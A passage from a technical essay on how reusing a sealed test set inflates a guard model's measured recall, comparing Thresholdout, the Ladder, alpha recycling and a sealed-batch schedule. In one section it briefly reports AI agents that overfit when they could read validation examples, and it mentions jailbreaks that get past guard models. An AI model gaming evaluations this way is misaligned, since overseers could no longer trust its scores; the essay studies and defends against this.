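Going from 100 models to 10,000 doubles log k and multiplies √k by ten, where k is the number of models. In cases between these two rates, the data needed for adaptive reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The √k rate also assumes that the evaluator adds carefully designed noise to its answers to protect the test set, so reporting exact scores can require more data. Telling users only which model is approximately the best does not remove the problem.

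The theorem can't be used to calculate how many positives a particular guard model needs, because its constants are unspecified. The number of criteria also matters less if users only compare models on one category at a time. With a one-point margin, there can then be at most 101 records for a single score, counting the first, and 1,301 for thirteen categories, which is a large increase but not an exponential one. Overall recall for services with different mixtures of harm is closer to the theorem's hard case, since each mixture weights the categories differently.

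Allouah and Duchi also measured the inflation in the majority-vote attacks described earlier. During each attack, they recorded the largest difference between the best score published on the reused questions and the best score so far on held-out questions. The table gives the 90th percentile of this difference, in points, over 250 trials.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Single score | Several scores |
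|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 3.5 | 11.9 |
| Average | | | 4.1 | 8.4 |

Not all of this is due to reuse. On HELM Lite, the attacker who saw only one score almost never learned anything, because fewer than one trial in a hundred produced a new record. The gap was still 2.0 points, which must come mostly from chance differences between the two sets of questions. The increase from 4.1 to 8.4 is better evidence of the effect of the extra feedback.

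Releasing feedback only after a clear improvement helped much more when there was only one score. Allouah and Duchi tested a minimum margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities. With that margin, the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones in 8.4% of trials with one score and 66.8% of trials with several. Wider margins reduced these false wins further but also withheld feedback on real improvements.

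Since Allouah and Duchi designed the attacks to exploit the feedback, these figures don't show how much inflation ordinary development causes.

### From benchmark accuracy to recall

A guard-model team that keeps the best of 30 configurations on its locked positives is doing roughly what the Delft researchers did. If the inflation is again between half a standard error and one standard error, its size depends on the number of positives. For a true recall of about 0.95, the calculation gives:

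| Positives | Standard error, in points | Inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| 124 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| 336 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

These figures are rough because they apply results about accuracy to recall. But even inflation of this size can matter. On the test with 336 positives and ten allowed misses, it amounts to two to four misses. A model with a true recall of 0.95 normally has a 5% chance of passing. That chance rises to 14% if its result is always two misses too favourable, and to 29% if it is always four misses too favourable.

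The stable rankings in the Delft experiment don't solve this problem. If every candidate's measured recall is one percentage point too high, the team can still pick the best candidate, but it may wrongly claim that this candidate's recall is at least 0.95.

Reuse may also inflate a guard model's scores more than it did for the models in these studies. A guard model usually has two classes, and Schneider and colleagues found more overtuning with two classes than with many, although the performance measures also differed. Kaggle entrants and the Delft search received only scores from the test set, whereas guard-model developers sometimes read the messages their model missed, which can inflate recall much faster.

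On the other hand, few teams search the way an attacker does. A team that picks its candidates on a development set and tests four releases a year on the locked set receives four results a year, not thousands. Even the AI agents that Bertran and colleagues studied overfitted little when they received only scores. Inflation also doesn't make the claim false if the model's true recall is well above the minimum. If true recall is 0.98 and the test shows 0.99, the claim of at least 0.95 is still true.

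A few score-only tests on a thousand or more independent positives will probably inflate the score by less than a point. With one or two hundred positives and dozens of candidates, inflation of one or two points is plausible, enough to turn a fail into a pass.

A single team would struggle to measure how much reuse has inflated its own guard model's measured recall. With 336 reused positives, the original draw alone gives that recall a standard error of 1.2 points, so the team couldn't reliably detect inflation of one point even by comparing it with recall on a very large fresh set. If 16 teams each made this comparison, the standard error of the average would fall to about 0.3 points, which would be small enough to detect one point of inflation.

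## Rules that keep a reused test set valid

A team that expects to submit ten releases of its guard model can ask the custodian for new positives each time or accept rules that let all ten releases share one set. Such rules limit what developers learn from each test, and some need far more positives than others. To compare them, suppose that a release passes only if it catches every positive, and that each rule must keep the chance of approving any release with a recall below 0.95 to at most 5% over all ten tests.

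### Fresh positives or a shared set

If the custodian uses fresh positives for each release, they divide the 5% equally among the ten tests, so each test has an error probability of 0.005. Since ln(0.005)/ln(0.95) is 103.3, each release needs 104 positives, or 1,040 in all. Developers can see everything after each test, including the text of every miss, because no later release will be tested on those messages. An operator who only wants to limit the error probability to 5% for each release needs 59 positives per release, or 590 in all. But if all ten releases were just below the minimum, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed.

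A shared set relies on the counting argument from Dwork and colleagues. If the custodian reports only pass or fail, and testing ends at the first pass, there are only ten releases the team could ever submit. The union bound then requires 10 × 0.95^n ≤ 0.05, which again gives 104 positives, but one set serves all ten tests.

If the team keeps testing after a pass, the tree contains 1,023 releases (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), and 1,023 × 0.95^n first falls below 0.05 at n = 194 positives.

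| Rule | Possible releases | Positives needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh positives for each test | 10, each on its own set | 1,040 |
| One set, pass or fail, ends at the first pass | 10 | 104 |
| One set, pass or fail, all ten tests | 1,023 | 194 |

A single leaked list of misses ruins the calculation, since 194 positives allow about 2.5 × 10^58 different lists and as many second releases.

The custodian can show developers a few missed messages if everyone agrees on the number beforehand. Developers can memorize the messages they see, so the guarantee has to come from the positives they haven't seen. If the custodian shows one missed message after the first test and reports only pass or fail from then on, the ten tests need 292 positives instead of 194. If the custodian may show up to five, the tests need 735.

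### Ending at a failure

A rule that ends testing at the first pass would be of little use to a team whose releases usually pass. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes more efficient rules for this situation. Several of the researchers work for the FDA.

In alpha recycling, when a release passes, the error probability reserved for its test moves on to later tests. In the simplest case, the team expects every release to pass and agrees to stop at the first failure. Each release can then be tested at the full 5% error probability, so 59 positives are enough for all ten releases.

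As long as every release passes, the developers receive the same answer each time, so the test positives have no influence on what they build. The sequence of releases is therefore fixed, and it may include some with recall below 0.95. If the first of these fails, testing ends, so the custodian can approve any of them only if the first one passes. The chance of that is at most 5%.

The same argument reduces the count when testing continues after a failure. Each failure starts a new run of releases, and only the first bad release in each run matters, so the custodian can count possible runs instead of possible releases.

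| Testing ends at | Runs to count | Positives needed |
|---|---|---|
| the first failure | 1 | 59 |
| the second failure | 10 | 104 |
| the third failure | 46 | 134 |
| the tenth test, whatever the results | 512 | 181 |

Dwork and colleagues use a similar budget in a method called SparseValidate. It answers any yes-or-no question about the hidden data, such as whether a model's score on that data is too low, and stops answering after a fixed number of questions or a fixed number of failures.

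Feng and colleagues go further by accounting for how similar the releases are. If two releases make nearly the same mistakes, testing the second adds little to the chance of a wrong approval. One of their methods uses the similarity between releases that fail in a row. In another, developers describe in advance how they would update the model without feedback, and the method gains power when the real releases resemble those hypothetical ones. In their experiments, these methods controlled the error rate and approved substantially more of the good updates than earlier methods. Developers have to set the rules for dividing the error probability before testing starts.

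A zero-miss test often fails good releases, and reuse makes this more likely because it requires more positives. A release with a true recall of 0.99 has a 55% chance of catching all 59 positives, but a 35% chance with 104 and a 16% chance with 181. A practical test has to allow some misses. To give this release at least an 80% chance of passing, a set needs 124 positives with two misses allowed if testing ends at the first failure, 216 with three allowed if it ends at the second, and 385 with five allowed if all ten tests go ahead.

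### Thresholdout

Developers often want a score, not just a pass or a fail. Thresholdout, the method that prevented overfitting in the random-data experiment, returns scores but reveals little about the hidden data. For a guard model, the custodian would need positives in both the development set and the locked set, and would choose a tolerance, an amount of random noise and a budget of corrections. For each release, the custodian then takes these steps:

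1. Calculate recall on the development positives and on the locked positives.
2. Add random noise to the tolerance, and check whether the difference between the two recalls exceeds it.
3. If it doesn't, report the development recall.
4. If it does, report the locked recall with some noise added, and subtract one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.04. If a release has a recall of 0.97 on the development set and 0.95 on the locked set, the custodian would normally report 0.97. The developers already knew that figure, so they learn only that the two recalls are close. If the recalls were 0.98 and 0.92, the custodian would report something like 0.925 and have one fewer correction left to give.

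The noise makes the answers differentially private, so replacing any one test example would barely change the probability of any answer. Developers therefore can't learn much about a particular message, however they choose their releases. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true value until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them expose overfitting.

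The proof's formula requires a test set with about 4.1 million positives for ten releases, an error of at most five percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one correction. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use. In their experiment on random data, they used much less noise, which worked but lacked the proof's guarantee. In a second version, they made 20 of the 10,000 attributes slightly informative. The analyst still found a good classifier, so the noise hadn't hidden the real pattern.

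Thresholdout is poorly suited to checking that recall is at least 0.95. With a tolerance of 0.04, it can answer 0.97 when recall on the locked set is 0.93. A smaller tolerance would use up the budget on chance differences, unless the set was very large. A one-sided version corrects the developers only when their own figure is too high. That suits a safety claim better, since underestimating recall does less harm, but overestimates within the tolerance can still go uncorrected.

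### The Ladder

Kaggle-style competitions need a public ranking, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, try to keep accurate without adding noise. The organizer chooses a margin. If a new score beats the best score so far by more than the margin, the organizer rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publishes it. Otherwise, the organizer repeats the old best score. With a margin of 0.01, a series of guard models might get these answers:

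| Release | Recall on the locked set | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.912 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.918 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.934 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.880 | 0.93 |

The developers never learn of small chance improvements, like the one from release 1 to release 2. The margin also limits the number of new records, so few histories are possible, and an organizer can describe any of them by listing the record-setting submissions and their rounded scores.

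From this count, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the published best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) after k submissions on n examples, if the organizer chooses the margin well. This bound depends on k only through its logarithm, whereas with exact scores the worst-case error grows in proportion to √k. They also show that no method can have a worst-case error smaller than order √(log k / n), even if entrants fix all their models in advance.

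One version of the Ladder sets its own margin and publishes a score only if the improvement is statistically significant. In a test with a deliberate attack, its scores had only a small bias, while those on an ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate. On real entries from a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. Little overfitting occurred in that competition, so this result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an accurate ranking, but it doesn't show that the Ladder prevents inflated scores.

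The guarantee covers only the best score so far. In the table, release 4 is much worse than release 3, but its developers see 0.93 again and can't tell whether it was slightly better, equal or far worse. That is acceptable in a competition, where only a team's best entry counts, but an operator about to deploy release 4 needs to know how that release performs. The theorem also requires tens of thousands of positives to keep the error within ten percentage points over ten submissions. It covers a single score, so publishing several, such as one for each category of harm, weakens the protection.

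A custodian could use the Ladder to help developers choose among candidates, then test the winner on a separate set of positives. The set used with the Ladder would be a well-protected development set.

### How little feedback developers need

Bertran and colleagues found that their AI agents overfitted little when they received only scores. The researchers also tested agents that learned only whether each model they submitted beat the best one so far. They ran this test three times on each of eight datasets, which included census records, gene-expression data, images and text. On hidden data from all eight datasets, these agents did as well as, or slightly better than, those that had received exact scores.

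Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between strategies that performed very differently, for which one bit is enough. One bit may not be enough for a mature guard model, where a real improvement might change the result for only two positives in a hundred.

The one-bit rule has a formal guarantee. Before starting, the researchers set a maximum of 50 submissions and seven improvements, counting the first submission as an improvement. By the jth improvement there are at most C(49, j − 1) possible histories, since the other j − 1 improvements could have occurred at any of 49 later submissions. With n examples, the error at that point is at most

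√(ln(2 × C(49, j − 1) / 0.00714) / 2n)

where 0.00714 is a seventh of the 5% error probability. All seven limits hold together with 95% confidence.

| Examples | First improvement | Seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 500 | 7.5 points | 14.9 points |

The observed differences between reused and hidden data were at most 1.9 points on the five classification datasets, well inside the limits. But 500 positives would be a large set for a guard model, and an uncertainty of 15 points would make a recall claim useless. A sharper version of the formula gives considerably tighter limits by using the fact that scores near 100% vary less. For a measured recall of 0.97 on 500 positives, it gives a lower bound of 0.937 at the first improvement and 0.890 at the seventh. The exact one-sided bound for a single test on fresh positives would be about 0.954.

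One-bit feedback protects the data only if agents have no other way to see it. In the researchers' stress test, agents that could read the validation examples clearly overfitted. A base model that saw the examples during its original training would have a similar advantage.

To detect this kind of cheating, the study has one agent summarize a successful strategy in a short prompt. A new agent then tries to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data, without the validation set. In the ordinary condition, prompts of 32 tokens (a token is often a word or part of one) were enough to come within 5% of the original score at 38 of 41 checkpoints. In the stress test, with prompts of up to 128 tokens, the new agents could not reproduce any of the 38 overfitted results and failed to reproduce 6 of the 64 others.

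A guard-model team could apply this idea by asking engineers who have never seen results from the test set to rebuild a release from a one-page recipe. If the rebuilt model does much worse on the reused positives, the original may be overfitted to them. A similar score is encouraging, but the formal guarantee covers only the rebuilt model.

### FDA's research on updated devices

According to FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, manufacturers naturally want to test several versions of a device on the same patients. The agency's researchers have been studying how much this distorts results since at least 2018, when Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk published *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*.

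The researchers simulated repeated rounds of development with five kinds of machine-learning algorithm. In each round, they modified and retrained an algorithm, then tested it on the same fairly small dataset. The measured AUC, the ranking measure that Skocik and colleagues used for their lock box, rose substantially above the true value in the population.

The researchers then put Thresholdout between the developers and the test data. The original method was for averages over single examples, such as accuracy or recall, but AUC compares every positive with every negative. *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues, 2021) covers AUC, for which the same kind of protection is possible because one example has only a limited effect. With 100 positives, for instance, replacing one can change the AUC by at most 0.01.

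Thresholdout reduced the bias but made the estimates more uncertain. Gossmann said in a conference talk that it greatly narrowed the gap between reported and true AUC (Borfitz, 2019, *Working Out The Riddles Of Adaptive Machine Learning*). This is good evidence that noise can help on datasets far smaller than the theory requires. But a guard model with an excellent AUC can still have a recall of 0.90 at the threshold the operator uses, so a correct AUC doesn't support a recall claim. The extra uncertainty also matters more for a claim about minimum recall, because it lowers the bound.

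A rule for approving updates must also specify which earlier version each update is compared with. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) examines automatic rules that approve an update if tests on monitoring data show that it is acceptably close to an earlier version. One rule compares every update with the originally approved version, and another compares it with the version currently in use. Under the second rule, small permitted losses can add up. If each release of a guard model may have a recall half a percentage point lower than the last, ten releases can lower recall from 0.97 to 0.92 without breaking the rule. Requiring every release to meet a fixed minimum recall prevents this.

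### Sizing a set for a planned number of tests

Some teams may prefer to track test set use with software. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) presents a system that calculates how large validation and test sets must be and prompts developers for new ones when the old ones are used up.

Developers can read every example in the validation set and study their model's errors there. The test set is encrypted so that only the people who label it can read it. After each new model, developers see a meter with five possible readings that shows how far the validation score differs from the test score. They also see an upper limit on how far the test score may be from the model's true score. A large difference between the validation and test scores means that developers have tuned the model to the validation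 set and should replace that set. When the system can no longer keep the test score's possible error within the agreed limit, it signals that a new test set is needed.

To size the test set, developers state an error tolerance ε and an error probability δ. For one model, the system needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

Testing T models, each on a fresh set, takes a total of T × ln(2T/δ) / 2ε² examples. With a tolerance of five points and δ = 0.05, one model needs 738 examples and ten need about 12,000. If all ten models share one set and each test returns one of five readings, the tree has about 2.4 million possible models (1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5^9). By the counting argument, the shared set then needs 3,680 examples, less than a third of the total for fresh sets. Hubis and colleagues say that the saving can reach a factor of ten, and they add shortcuts for particular situations, such as when developers aren't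 trying to cheat.

For recall, these numbers are again counts of positives. They are much larger than the 59 or 104 of the zero-miss tests because the system has to estimate every score to within five points in either direction, including scores near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. A team that only needs to know whether recall is at least 0.95 can use the binomial calculation and skip most of the labeling.

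Hubis and colleagues assume that developers' decisions don't affect the environment, and they call this assumption fundamental. A guard model easily violates it, because users reword the requests that the model blocks.

### A schedule for sealed batches

A workable schedule limits how often a team uses a test set and how long the team keeps it. The following plan is for a team that submits about four releases a year and wants to claim a recall of at least 0.95.

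1. The custodian collects recent positives, at most one per user, and seals a batch of 192 with a published hash.
2. The registered plan allows up to four tests on the batch, with three misses each. It closes the batch at the second failure, after the fourth test, or after a year, whichever comes first.
3. Developers choose each candidate on the development set. The custodian tests it and reports only a pass or a fail.
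4. When the batch closes, developers receive all of it, including every result for every message, and can use it for training.
5. The next release is tested on a new batch from more recent traffic.

With four tests and closure at the second failure, there are four runs to count, so each gets an error probability of 1.25%. A release with a true recall of 0.95 has a 1.22% chance of missing at most three of 192 positives, which is just within that limit. The chance of approving any bad release on the batch is therefore below 5%. A release with a true recall of 0.99 has an 87% chance of passing each test.

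The limits have to be final, because the calculation no longer applies if a fourth release narrowly fails and the team persuades the custodian to allow a fifth test. When the custodian runs an old release on a new batch to compare the two versions of the test, that run also counts as one of the four tests if developers learn the result.

The plan needs only 192 positives a year, but at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a simple random sample would have to contain about 1.9 million messages to include that many. This is the main reason to reuse a batch. With fresh positives for each of the four releases and the same total error, the team would need 768 positives.

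Batches need an expiry date because traffic changes even when nobody has used up the tests. A batch from January supports a claim about January's messages. If a new jailbreak spreads in March or the service opens in another country, the custodian should retire the batch early and collect positives that include the change. *Data Split Strategies for Evolving Predictive Models* proposes three workflows for dividing newly collected data among training, validation and test sets as a model develops.

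Retired batches are useful to developers because they contain real positives with careful labels. But no user should have messages in both a retired batch and a new one, because developers who read the retired batch would then know something about the new one.

### Whether coarse feedback hides faults

Engineers may object that these rules withhold the information they need to make the product safer. A team that is told only "fail" doesn't know whether its model missed four messages or forty, or whether the misses have anything in common. The custodian may also have a message that shows how people currently get past the guard model. Noise can also hide a small but real fall in recall.

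Most of this information can come from a separate development set drawn from the same traffic, which developers can read as often as they like. Hubis and colleagues designed their system around this division. A fault that affects 1% of positives has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 299 development positives, and retired batches add more positives every year. Results from Bertran and colleagues also suggest that developers with plenty of training data can make good progress with very little feedback from the hidden set.

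But a rare and serious fault may appear only in the sealed batch. If the guard model misses a detailed request for help with killing a named person, withholding that message from the developers to preserve a statistic would be hard to defend. The custodian can then close the batch at once and give it to the developers. Releases that already passed keep their approval under the original error limit, although the operator may still want to withdraw one because of the fault. Testing the next release then requires another 192 positives, and the plan should say in advance who may decide to close a batch early.
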